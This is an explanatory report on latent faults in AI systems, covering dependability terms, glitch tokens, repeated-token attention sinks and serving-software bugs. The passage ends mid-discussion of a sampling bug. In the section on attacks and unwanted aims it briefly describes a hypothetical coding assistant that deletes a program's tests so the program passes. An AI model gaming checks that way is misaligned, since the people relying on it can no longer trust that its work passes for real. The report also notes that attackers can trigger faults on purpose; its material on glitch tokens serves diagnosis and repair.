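# How unusual conditions trigger hidden faults in AI systems

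## What is a latent fault, and what does it mean to trigger one?

A latent fault is a defect in a system that has no effect until a particular condition, its trigger, sets it off. Engineers have been finding such faults in operating systems, aircraft and telephone exchanges for decades. AI systems can have them in the same kinds of chips and software that other systems use, and also in the trained model, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than programmed line by line. The trigger may be an odd string of text, a period of heavy use, a warm processor or an unusual scene on the road. Because the trigger is rare, a system can pass its tests and work for months before anyone encounters the fault.

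Suppose a company offers a cooking assistant that runs on a language model. To save memory, the company's software moves any conversation that has sat idle for an hour into cheaper storage and rebuilds it when the user comes back. The rebuilding code mistakenly starts from the second message, so the first one disappears. One evening a user begins by saying she is allergic to nuts, then talks about dinner for ten minutes and gets sensible answers. The next morning she returns to the same conversation, asks for a dessert, and gets a recipe for almond cake. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a real bug in the AI company's coding tool that also needed a session to sit idle for over an hour.

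### From fault to failure

The usual vocabulary comes from dependability research, the branch of computing that studies when people can justifiably rely on a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault, an error and a failure. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, in this case when the almond cake appears on the user's screen. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, here the rebuilt conversation with its first message missing. The fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error, here the line of code that starts from the second message. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant the rest of the time. *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016), a catalogue of techniques for very large computers, uses *latent*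 to mean dormant.

A fault is called the "adjudged" cause of an error because somebody has to decide where the search for causes stops. A programmer may have written a faulty line because they were tired, and they may have been tired because of a deadline. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell say in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* that the concept of a fault exists to stop this regress, and that different people will stop it at different points. A developer would blame the line of code, and a manager might blame the test that nobody wrote.

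The chain also repeats from one component to the next. When the storage code hands over a damaged conversation, it has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the model downstream. The model receives a conversation in which nobody mentioned nuts, so almond cake is a good reply, and an engineer who looks for the fault inside the model won't find it there. External faults can also come from nature, such as a cosmic ray striking a memory chip. They do damage only where the system already has a matching weakness, such as missing shielding, which the dependability literature calls a vulnerability.

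Other authors divide the chain differently. Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, uses six stages and explains them with a car. A weak joint in the brake pipe is a defect, the broken joint is a fault, and the falling level of brake fluid is an error. The driver notices none of this until they press the pedal, and only then does the system malfunction, degrade and perhaps fail. Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016) point out in *The landscape of software failure cause models* that the IEEE's software glossary uses "error" for what Avižienis and colleagues call a fault, so readers of incident reports need to watch for the difference.

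### The trigger is separate from the fault

In the cooking example, the trigger is the gap of more than an hour. The gap isn't a defect, and the user did nothing odd by going to bed. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, applied the distinction between fault and trigger systematically at IBM. They examined the faults that surfaced in an operating system of several million lines during the two years after its release. For each fault, they recorded the broad condition that exposed it: a restart, recovery from an earlier failure, work near a resource limit, or an unusual combination of hardware or software. They recorded this separately from the symptom, such as a crash or a wrong output, because one trigger can lead to many symptoms and one symptom can have many triggers. Different triggers peaked at different times after release, and they note that some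 faults stay dormant for several years while customers use the software.

The fault in the cooking assistant exists in every copy of the software. How often it causes harm depends on how often it is triggered, and therefore on how people use the product. If users began to keep one conversation going for weeks, failures would become more common even though the code had not changed. An engineer can also remove the trigger without fixing the fault, for instance by buying more memory so that conversations never go into storage. The failures could then return if someone later cut the memory to save money.

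Research has focused mostly on faults rather than on the conditions that trigger them. Feinbube and colleagues collected 156 papers that model the causes of software failure and found that many covered only defects in source code, while models of the conditions that activate a fault were rare. This gap also causes trouble in AI work. *The challenge of reproducible ML* (2021) ran training experiments on versions of PyTorch, a widely used software framework for building models, that contained known bugs. The study could not confirm that the bugs were triggered during these runs, because that depended on which parts of PyTorch a run used and on the settings used to build the framework. A run that doesn't trigger a bug provides no evidence about the bug's effects, and the paper calls this uncertainty a huge limitation.

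### Why an error may vanish

Triggering a fault does not always cause a failure. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) lists three conditions that software testers use: execution must reach the faulty code, the program's state must become wrong as a result, and the wrong state must spread to the output. In the cooking assistant, execution reaches the fault whenever someone resumes after an hour. If the first message was blank, dropping it leaves the state correct. If the message was about nuts and the user now asks how long to boil an egg, the state is wrong but the answer is still right.

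*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) puts that last case in symbols. Let *s* be the state of the faulty program just after the fault, *s′* the state of a repaired version at the same point, and *out* and *out′* their outputs. The error has vanished when

s ≠ s′ and out = out′.

A wrong value that causes no failure is said to be masked. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons this can happen. The system may have redundancy, deliberate or accidental, that compensates for the wrong value. The system may also never use the value, or overwrite it before using it. For example, a flipped bit in memory has no effect until a program reads it, and it is gone once a program writes over it.

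Masking greatly reduces the number of failures a fault causes. Suppose one conversation in a hundred resumes after an hour and loses a message, and the answer depends on that message in one of every twenty such cases. The fault then damages one conversation in a hundred but spoils the answer in only one in two thousand, so the bug will look twenty times rarer in the company's complaint log than it is. Deliberate redundancy has a similar drawback. If three computers vote and one fails, the output stays correct, and the operators won't know that only two are working unless something reports the failure.

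*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of hardware faults in language models into three groups. The fault may be masked, it may cause a crash that someone will notice, or it may change the output without warning. Engineers call the last case silent data corruption.

### Why some faults look random

Programmers have nicknames for two kinds of fault. A *Bohrbug*, named after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom, appears every time a definite set of conditions holds. A *Mandelbug*, named after the Mandelbrot set, has causes so complex that it seems to appear unpredictably. A common example is a race condition, where the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) found signs that more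 factors, some of them indirect, must coincide to trigger a Mandelbug than a Bohrbug.

The cooking bug is strictly a Bohrbug, because it happens every time after an hour's wait. But a support engineer who types the user's messages into a fresh conversation will get a nut-free dessert on every attempt, and may well conclude that the model's output just varies. Much apparent randomness arises this way, when the trigger includes some state that nobody recorded. Time since the last restart is a classic example. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) cites the Patriot missile-defence system, whose calculation of time became less accurate the longer the machine stayed on.

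The proportion of each kind of fault varies with the software studied. Jim Gray of the computer maker Tandem observed in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) that faults in production software are often transient, so that a retry succeeds. In the study of embedded systems, 61.4% of 520 software faults were Bohrbugs, which the study notes is a high share, and 36.5% were Mandelbugs. These findings can both be true because testing catches repeatable faults most easily, so in better-tested software a larger share of the remaining faults will be hard to reproduce. In deep-learning software, bugs that involve graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI) are reproducible less often than bugs in training code, according to *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024), which points to poorly understood interactions with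 the hardware and its drivers.

### How a language model produces text

Understanding where faults can hide in an AI system requires a rough idea of how the system turns a question into an answer. A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called the tokenizer splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Chai and colleagues used in their experiments, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers adjusted during training to reflect how the token is used in text.

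The embeddings of the user's tokens then pass through 28 layers of arithmetic. Most of it is multiplication by large tables of learned numbers, the weights, and in each layer a token's list also picks up information from the tokens before it. At the end comes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

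where z(i) is the logit of token *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software either takes the token with the highest score, which is greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes two phases of this process. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt together, produces the first token of the answer, and saves intermediate results in the key-value cache. In *decoding*, it uses the latest token and the cache to produce the next token, and repeats this until the answer ends. An error that changes one token therefore changes the text the model uses to compute every later token, so the rest of the answer can drift from what it would have been.

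An error that doesn't change which token is chosen has no visible effect at that step, though it may remain in the cache. Suppose a model uses greedy decoding, and the best candidate has a logit of 14 and the runner-up 11. An error of half a point won't change the choice. If the logits are 12.01 and 12.00, however, an error of 0.02 can swap their order. The same small error may therefore have no effect on a thousand prompts and then change the answer to the next one.

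### Batches, training steps and rounding

GPUs are efficient only on big multiplications, so the serving software collects requests from different users and processes them together as a batch. Training uses batches too, of example texts. In one training step the software runs the model on a batch and computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then works out the gradient, which tells for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

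new weight = old weight − η × gradient,

with η a small number that sets the size of the step. A wrong gradient goes straight into the weights, and the next step starts from there.

All these numbers have limited precision. A common format, bfloat16, spends sixteen bits on each: one for the sign *s*, eight for an exponent *e* and seven for a fraction *f*. Leaving aside special cases such as zero, the value is

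(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128).

A number format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits can represent very large and very small numbers, but it has only 128 steps between one power of two and the next. The steps are about 0.008 wide between 1 and 2, and 2 wide between 256 and 512, so the format cannot represent 257. Under the usual rounding rule, 256 + 1 becomes 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 256 + 2 = 258, so the result depends on the order of addition.

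Rounding can also cancel a weight update during training. For example, subtracting 0.001 from a weight of 1 in bfloat16 gives 1. Engineers commonly keep running sums and a master copy of the weights in a more precise format, which reduces the discrepancies but doesn't eliminate them. The size of a batch can also affect how the software splits up its sums, so other people's requests can become part of the hidden state that affects one user's answer. The difference is usually far too small to matter, except when two logits are nearly equal or a bug elsewhere magnifies its effect.

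### Where the fault can sit

An AI product has several layers, and each can have its own faults. The examples in the table are illustrations, except the familiar one about the cooking assistant.

| Layer | A latent fault | Its trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | All the training scans of a disease came from one brand of scanner | A scan from another brand |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary includes a token that the training text almost never contained | A user pastes in that string |
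| Serving software and compiler | A routine mishandles texts that exactly fill a block of memory | A prompt of just that length |
| Chips | A circuit multiplies certain numbers wrongly when warm | Heavy work on a hot day |
| Surrounding product | The code that restores a conversation drops the first message | A break of over an hour |
| Design assumptions | The designers assumed that network outages last seconds | An outage that lasts an hour |

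The compiler in the third row turns a model's mathematical description into instructions for a particular chip. In the last row, unlike the others, every part may work exactly as its maker intended. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise a bad design decision as a fault only after it has led to a failure.

There is decent evidence that the software layers contain many silent faults. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) separates bugs inside frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow from the mistakes people make when they build systems with them. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) reviewed 1,168 reported issues and found 77 reproducible bugs in TensorFlow that caused wrong behaviour without any warning. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu et al., 2025) catalogued 929 real bugs in the engines that serve language models.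 According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), which summarises that work, more than 35% of the issues showed up as something other than a crash, such as a wrong output or a hang. These counts include only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, and they give little indication of how often users encounter such bugs.

### Attacks and unwanted aims

An attacker can look for a latent fault and trigger it on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues mention someone who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that let him past its security. A broken fan might heat the same memory by accident. The weakness is the same in both cases, and the repair often is too. But the attacker can search for the trigger and repeat it as often as he likes, so its natural rarity doesn't slow him down. Someone can also plant a fault along with its trigger, as in a logic bomb. This report covers accidents,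 where the rarity of the trigger matters a good deal.

A model can also misbehave competently. For example, a coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Its chips and tokenizer work correctly, and it carries out a workable plan. Its training objective could fairly be called a fault in the broad sense used in the dependability literature, but this is a different problem from an assistant that produces gibberish whenever a certain string appears. A malfunctioning system usually loses competence when the trigger arrives, whereas the test-deleting assistant needs its competence to misbehave, so repairing tokenizers and chips won't help. The distinction is less clear in some cases, for instance when a rare input brings out a bad habit left over from training.

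### What counts as correct

All the definitions above depend on "correct service", which is hard to define for a learned model. Avižienis and colleagues recognized this problem in ordinary software. They judge failure against the system's intended function, because the written specification may itself be wrong, and they accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Such disputes are easy to settle for a sorting program but harder for a language model, because no document gives the right answer to every prompt. There are only examples, guidelines and tests that cover a tiny part of what people will ask.

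Researchers who inject hardware faults get around this by comparing the model's output with and without the fault. Chai and colleagues count any token that differs from the fault-free output as silent data corruption. Huang and colleagues use greedy decoding, so that the same prompt gives the same answer every time and any difference must come from the injected fault. This is a clear test, but only of whether the fault changed the output. If a flipped bit changes "begin" to "start", the change counts as corruption even though no user would mind. A wrong answer also counts as correct if it matches the fault-free output.

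How confidently we can call something a failure therefore depends on the layer of the system. A chip that makes 3 × 5 anything but 15 has failed. Serving software should give the same logits as a trusted reference, up to rounding. Suggesting almond cake to a user with a nut allergy is clearly a failure, but if her lost first message had only asked for short replies, a long one might have passed as ordinary variation and the fault would have remained unfixed. The hardest cases are in the weights. When a model misreads a scan from an unfamiliar machine, the hospital may call it a failure, while the developer replies that nobody promised it would work on that machine.

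## How can ordinary text make a language model malfunction?

A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that the model handles abnormally. The fault has no effect until someone's text contains the matching string, which can be otherwise harmless. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. The model gave a sensible answer when the researchers asked it about the game studio Nitrome, but when they deleted one space, leaving the string "TheNitrome", it discussed curry dishes. With the space, the tokenizer had split the studio's name into "Nit" and "rome", but without it, "TheNitrome" matched a single token that the model had barely learned to use.

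### How a token misses its training

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, usually with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes as tokens, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its set size. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to everything users type.

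*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces glitch tokens to a mismatch between the sample of text used to choose a model's tokens and the text on which developers later train the model. A string that is common in the sample gets its own token even if it hardly occurs in the training text. A single document can be enough to cause this. In StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, Land and Bartolo traced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch" to one file that lists solutions to a Wordle game by dialect.

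Byte-pair encoding also leaves some intermediate tokens almost unused. To build the token "TheNitromeFan", the algorithm first had to build "TheNitrome". Whenever the full name appears in the training text, the last merge absorbs the shorter token, so the model almost never receives "TheNitrome" on its own.

Suppose a token never occurs in the training text at all. Most models keep one set of numbers for reading a token and another for predicting it. The model never looks up the numbers for reading this token, its embedding, so they never receive a gradient. The only thing that may still change them is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

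new weight = old weight × (1 − ηλ),

with η the step size and λ a small constant. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, half a million steps shrink an unused embedding to about three ten-millionths of its starting size. Without weight decay, the embedding keeps its starting values. Either way the numbers hold no information about how people use the string, and the later layers compute with them regardless.

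Models that share a tokenizer provide good evidence for this account. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B built its tokenizer from the same text they used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 severely under-trained tokens in that model. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and they confirmed 178 such tokens in it.

### From SolidGoldMagikarp to systematic tests

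Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to the problem in 2023 on the forum LessWrong. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) recounts that strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "petertodd" produced strange results in the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J, and that small changes to the prompt could alter those results considerably. When Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "Distribute". Land and Bartolo later confirmed that the token for this string was severely under-trained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2, although all three models use the same tokenizer. The token begins with a space, so the same letters without a space in front may not trigger the fault.

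Li and colleagues then tested the whole vocabularies of seven models: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, two sizes of Llama 2 from Meta, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B. These models use three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens in total. For each token, they asked the model to repeat the string, to spell it with hyphens between the letters, and to give its length. They turned off random sampling and ran each test five times. They found 7,895 glitch tokens, but they define a glitch token in two ways, once as a token the model fails to repeat and once as a token on which it fails any of the three tasks.

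They sorted the abnormal responses into five kinds. The last two columns show how often each kind occurred when a model failed to repeat a token.

| Response | Example | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | "wurden" becomes "werden" | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Incapability | The model declines to repeat a slur | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hallucinatory completion | "davidjl" becomes "justice" | 0.8% | 15.5% |
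| Question repetition | The model repeats the instruction instead of the string | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Random characters | "]!=" becomes "]=!=" | 72.4% | 29.7% |

The 7,895 tokens are unlikely to all share the same cause. A model that declines to repeat a slur is probably following its safety training. A model trained mostly on English may confuse "wurden", an everyday German word, with a similar word. Language models also miscount the letters of ordinary words. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three popular collections of instructions and chat conversations, averaged over the models, which they take as a sign of how serious the problem is. But tokens that frequent can hardly all be rare strings that training missed, so some of these failures must have another explanation.

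### Searching a large vocabulary

Testing every token in a vocabulary typically took Li and colleagues over a week, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Land and Bartolo read the signs of poor training directly from the weights. One sign is an embedding whose numbers are all close to zero. Another comes from the numbers used for prediction. Every training step lowers the score of tokens that were not the right next word, and a token that is never right gets the same push every time. Untrained tokens therefore end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the prediction vectors of some tokens known to be unused, call the result *u*, and compute for every other vector *e*

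distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|),

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that would make a normal token very likely to appear. They count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%. They could check the method on OLMo because its developers shared counts of how often each token occurred in training. The warning signs tracked these counts across ten orders of magnitude. Testing 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 of them, and testing only a shortlist of 993 confirmed 175, so the shortlist misses few.

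GlitchProber, built by Zhang and colleagues, detects glitch tokens from a model's internal values as it reads them. The researchers first label a small sample of tokens by asking the model to repeat them. They record the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, along with other values from the middle layers. They compress this data, train a simple classifier on it to tell glitch tokens from normal ones, and run the classifier on the rest of the vocabulary. In Llama 2, the two groups differed most in layers 19 to 31, close to the output, which suggests that a small early disturbance grows as it passes through the model. Across five models, the classifier reached an average F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean that it found every glitch token and raised no false alarms.

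Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, use no labelled sample. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure how uncertain it is about what comes next, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. The search starts from one token and computes how the entropy would change if its embedding moved slightly. It uses this to estimate the entropy of the 32 tokens with the most similar embeddings, tests the eight most promising, and continues from the one with the highest entropy. Wu and colleagues accept a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts. Over ten models, the first thousand tokens tested included 612 glitch tokens on average, about 10% more than the best earlier method they compared.

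That comparison excluded GlitchProber because it needs labelled examples, so it is unclear which tool finds more glitch tokens. The two probably have different weaknesses, since a classifier may miss a kind of glitch token that was absent from its sample, while an entropy search may miss tokens that give a confident wrong answer. Both also need access to the model's internals, so only the developers of most commercial models can use these tools on them.

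### How common are glitch tokens now?

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent figures, from repetition, spelling and length tests on every vocabulary entry of ten models. The table shows the six models with model cards from 2026. The repetition percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails any of the three tests |
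|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 7.4% | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |

These numbers are far higher than those of Land and Bartolo, who estimated in 2024 that 0.1% to 1% of a typical vocabulary was severely under-trained. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. For Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 tokens. Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 in the chat version of that model, a fifth of its vocabulary, because they included every token that the model failed to repeat exactly. Land and Bartolo also left out tokens that hold only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces. Tang and colleagues kept the partial characters and asked the models to spell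 them byte by byte, though few users would notice if a model failed at that.

The share of a vocabulary made up of glitch tokens is also a poor guide to how often people encounter them. Tang and colleagues found a glitch token in an average of 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks, and in 7.6% of the programming problems. When they repaired the tokens in 489 of these cases, only seven answers switched between right and wrong. The fault was triggered in the other cases too, but something masked it. A model can usually solve a maths problem without understanding one odd string in it.

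Glitch tokens are more likely to cause errors when the task depends on the string itself. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them on three tasks: answering a question about something with that name, copying a sentence containing the string, and completing code that uses it as an identifier. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. A programmer with an unusual variable name is therefore more likely to encounter such errors than someone who asks for a recipe.

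### Repairing a token without changing the model

Early repairs changed values inside the model. GlitchProber, for instance, moves unusual values back towards the normal range, and Zhang and colleagues report that this repaired about half of the glitch tokens. Many companies are reluctant to alter a model they have already tested, so Tang and colleagues changed only how the text is split. In their example, one model described a fort-building game when "fortawesome" was a single token, but correctly described an icon library when a space split it into "fort awesome".

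Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can repair it but also break normal tokens, because merges build on each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, this approach repaired 36.8% of glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of normal ones, and the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. In Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the merge for the glitch token "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which had worked well.

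GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and swaps the token after the splitting is done. For each glitch token, the software looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes. It ranks them with a quick estimate and tries up to eight on the model. A sequence has to pass one repetition, one spelling and one length check. It also gets a score from twelve further test prompts:

score = repaired/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8.

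Here *repaired* counts the prompts that only the new split passes, *broken* counts those that only the original token passes, *passed* counts all those the original passes, and *added* is the number of extra tokens. If the original passes three prompts, a new split that repairs eight and adds two tokens scores about 0.66. If the split also breaks one of the three, its score falls just below zero and the software rejects it. The highest-scoring split above 0.05 must then pass four new prompts before it goes into a table of replacements. When a user's text later produces a listed token, the system substitutes the stored sequence.

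GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens in the ten models, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%. This reduced the share of the vocabulary that failed a test from 14.9% to 2.3%. Building the table took from 20 minutes to about two hours on eight GPUs, and the average delay for users rose by less than 0.1%. Tang and colleagues also report that no normal token got worse, but the design guarantees this because the system never replaces normal tokens.

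Testing whether a replacement disturbs the words around it is a better check for side effects. Accuracy on questions about the neighbouring text changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of the seven benchmark answers that changed, five improved and two got worse. On the tasks that depended on the string, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. This is a large improvement, but well below the headline repair rate, which was measured on the same three kinds of task that the search used to choose its replacements.

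This kind of repair doesn't work for every glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% had no usable alternative split, often because they were single bytes or very short. Developers must also rebuild the table after each change to the model or tokenizer. All these results come from Tang and colleagues' own tests.

### Unusual splits are often harmless

GlitchPatch works only because a model can often read a word that is split into unfamiliar pieces. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this ability directly in *Broken Tokens?*. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary allows many other splits. For example, it might always turn "cat" into one token, although its vocabulary also contains "c" and "at". Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, first with randomly chosen splits of the text and then with a separate token for every character. The models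 had never seen such splits in training.

Qwen-2.5-7B kept an average of 93.4% of its normal performance when its input was split into tokens at random, and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Some individual results were much worse than these averages. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, random splits cut OLMo-2's score from 77.0% to 39.6%. Still, an input can be entirely new to a model without causing a breakdown. Such input probably causes less trouble than a glitch token because each piece has a well-trained embedding and only the combination is new.

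Models do better on some tasks when text is split in a non-standard way. Llama-3.1 normally splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The standard split had been making the model worse at arithmetic. Splitting words into characters also raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%.

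A model's tolerance for oddly split text depends on how developers trained it. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, produced gibberish when the prompt was split into single characters. One answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Models became robust once developers trained them on examples of instructions and answers. Zheng and colleagues think both kinds of model grasp the meaning but process the odd splits as if they were misspellings. A base model continues in the same misspelled style, whereas a chat model has learned to write its answer as a separate, fluent text.

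### When one token repeats too often

A long run of one ordinary token can also make a model malfunction. After many repetitions of the word "poem", for example, LLaMA-1 produced a passage about the United States in the nineteenth century. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. A user could trigger the fault by accident by pasting in a damaged log file with the same word on every line.

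The explanation starts with attention, the step in which a token picks up information from earlier ones. Each token *j* offers a list of numbers v(j), and the layer computes a weighted average,

output = Σ w(j) v(j),

where the weights w(j) add up to 1. In many models the first token of a text receives a very large share of the attention, although it may mean nothing. Researchers call it an attention sink. It gives the model somewhere harmless to put attention that it doesn't need elsewhere, and this seems to help it write fluently.

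To create the sink, the model must identify the first token. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer does this indirectly. The first token has nothing before it, so its weighted average contains only its own numbers, which acts as a mark. A couple of specific neurons in an early layer detect this mark and add very large values to the token's list of numbers, and later layers then attend to it heavily.

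Suppose the text contains ten ordinary tokens and then a thousand copies of "poem". Every copy contributes the same numbers *v*, so averaging any number of copies gives *v* again. If all the weights were equal, the ten other tokens would contribute only about 1% of the result. The next layer therefore receives almost the same input for the last "poem" as it would for a "poem" at the start of a text. Information about position doesn't distinguish the two, because these models use it to set the weights and leave *v* unchanged. The neurons respond to each repeated token as if it were the first in the text, which creates many attention sinks.

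Yona and colleagues tested this by switching off the neurons, which greatly reduced the abnormal values for both the real first token and the repeated ones. They then wrote a small patch that holds a neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. In the examples they show, the patched model kept repeating the word as it should. With the patch, scores on five benchmarks changed by anywhere from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.0. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, though Mistral-7B lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five.

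Creating the false sinks took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Repeating some words, such as "dust", doesn't create them in LLaMA-2 at all, and nobody has fully explained why. Filtering out repeated words would not remove the fault, because some pairs of different tokens, such as "elements description", activate the same neurons.

### A known cause or a guess?

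The evidence for an internal cause is strongest when researchers change one thing inside the system and the malfunction goes away. Yona and colleagues did this by changing the neurons, but they showed the effect on the model's answers only through examples. They also say it is still unclear why a malfunctioning model sometimes reproduces its training data.

GlitchPatch provides a similar test for glitch tokens, changing the token numbers but not the text or the model. If the model can then repeat the string, the original token was almost certainly part of the problem. The test is less convincing for spelling and length tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that smaller pieces also help a model count the letters of normal words, so a finer split could improve the result even if the original token was well trained. This objection probably affects only part of the result, since the repair rate for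 tokens that failed repetition was 82.2%.

Outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence when they study commercial models. Land and Bartolo knew which tokenizer GPT-4 uses, and they had already found under-trained tokens in open models that share much of its vocabulary. When GPT-4 also failed on many of these strings, poor training was a reasonable explanation, although they couldn't inspect the model's weights to confirm it. They found some problem strings in Claude 2.1 in a similar way, but none of those strings caused failures in the Claude 3 models.

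Most reports about the newest commercial models are even weaker evidence. Tang and colleagues say that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing a user's bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens and a forum post about "glitch text". An under-trained token could cause such a loop, but so might a long repetition that creates false attention sinks. Faults in the serving software can also put wrong characters into an answer. A user who has only a chat window can add a space to the suspicious string and try again. If the answer improves, the string probably mattered, but the space changes both the text and the tokens, so the user can't be sure why.

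## How do load, timing and settings trigger bugs in the software that runs a model?

In late August 2025, Claude, a family of language models from Anthropic, sometimes answered English questions with Thai characters in the middle of the text. Anthropic traced the problem to the software that runs the models. This software groups requests into batches, spreads the arithmetic over many chips, uses the model's scores to pick each token, and manages the caches. A fault in it may depend on how many people are online, which server gets a request, or how long a user pauses between messages. If the user's words play no part, rewording the prompt won't reveal the cause.

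### A workaround that hid a second fault

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse that summer. One, which Anthropic calls latent, was in XLA, the compiler for Google's AI chips (TPUs), and interfered with the choice of the next token.

Claude's software chooses tokens by top-p sampling. It keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, "a" 0.03 and "the" 0.01. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps these three and picks "Paris" about 96 times in 100. If a bug removes "Paris" from the list, the software has to pick another token, however good the model is.

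In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. They added a workaround for that case. The cause turned out to be a mismatch in precision. The models compute probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's processor works natively in a 32-bit format, so by default the compiler may run some operations in 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most likely ran at different precisions and identified different ones.

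As a simplified example, suppose one operation uses 0.802 as the highest token probability, while another rounds the same number to 0.8008, the nearest value in bfloat16. If the software keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the maximum, it compares the token's 0.8008 with the maximum of 0.802 and discards the most likely token.

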